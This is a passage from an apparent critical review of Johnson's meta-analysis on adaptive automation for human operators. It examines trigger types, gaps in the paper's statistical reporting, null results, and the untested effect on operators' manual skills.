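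Johnson's adaptive category is also mixed. It includes adaptable systems, in which the user makes the change, and systems with fixed triggers, which respond to events. Some of the 35 studies may therefore have compared a fixed trigger with manual work.

The numbers themselves also call for caution. Johnson describes calculating how much the studies disagreed and checking for publication bias, but the results section gives neither result. The paper does not list the 35 studies, and two that it cites as evidence on workload, Park and colleagues (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2020), are missing from the references. The three confidence intervals all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average. That would be a strange coincidence if a different set of studies measured each outcome, so the figures are probably rounded. The results are best read as a sign that adaptive automation usually helps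 somewhat compared with whatever it replaced.

Johnson found that triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest benefits, followed by event-based triggers. Performance-based triggers gave the smallest and least consistent benefits. She suggests that people can experience a performance trigger as a correction. An operator who has made a small mistake and is about to fix it may resent software that takes over at that moment. Sauer and colleagues' participants reported more anxiety and fatigue under a performance trigger, which fits this account.

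The two experiments closest to command and control don't fit Johnson's ranking so well. The Dutch naval system relied mainly on performance measures, and the vehicle experiment relied entirely on one, yet both experiments found a benefit. This may be because a slow reply to a signal or an unnoticed map change is less obviously a failure than an error the operator can see, so help that follows it may feel less like a reprimand. The ranking may also reflect the tasks rather than the triggers, because Johnson compared different studies and doesn't give an effect size for each type of trigger. The ranking is a reason to test a performance trigger carefully with operators, but not to reject it without testing.

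Event-based triggers came second. Johnson finds them generally effective and straightforward, especially for emergencies and faults. Because these triggers are fixed, they provide part of the benefit she attributes to adaptive automation without measuring the operator.

Only around half of the studies found that people did their main task faster or more accurately with adaptive support. According to Johnson, null results typically occurred when the ordinary automation already handled the task well or the adaptive rules were poorly tuned, and they were more common when workload was low. The workload pattern fits the rest of the evidence, since the naval benefit came from busy scenarios and the descent aid helped most in heavy traffic. Poor tuning is a weaker explanation, because supporters of adaptive automation can use it to explain any disappointing result. Johnson's main example is Sauer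 and colleagues' 2012 experiment, which she describes as low-stress. But part of that experiment took place in loud noise, and no mode was clearly better in that part either.

The evidence is thinnest on operators' skills. None of the 35 studies measured them over the long term, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between people who had used adaptive support and those who had used static support. The other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive support, because the software had done the critical parts. A crew that hands its tracks to the software on every busy watch would get most of its manual practice on quiet ones, and nobody has measured how well such a crew would handle a busy watch if the software failed.
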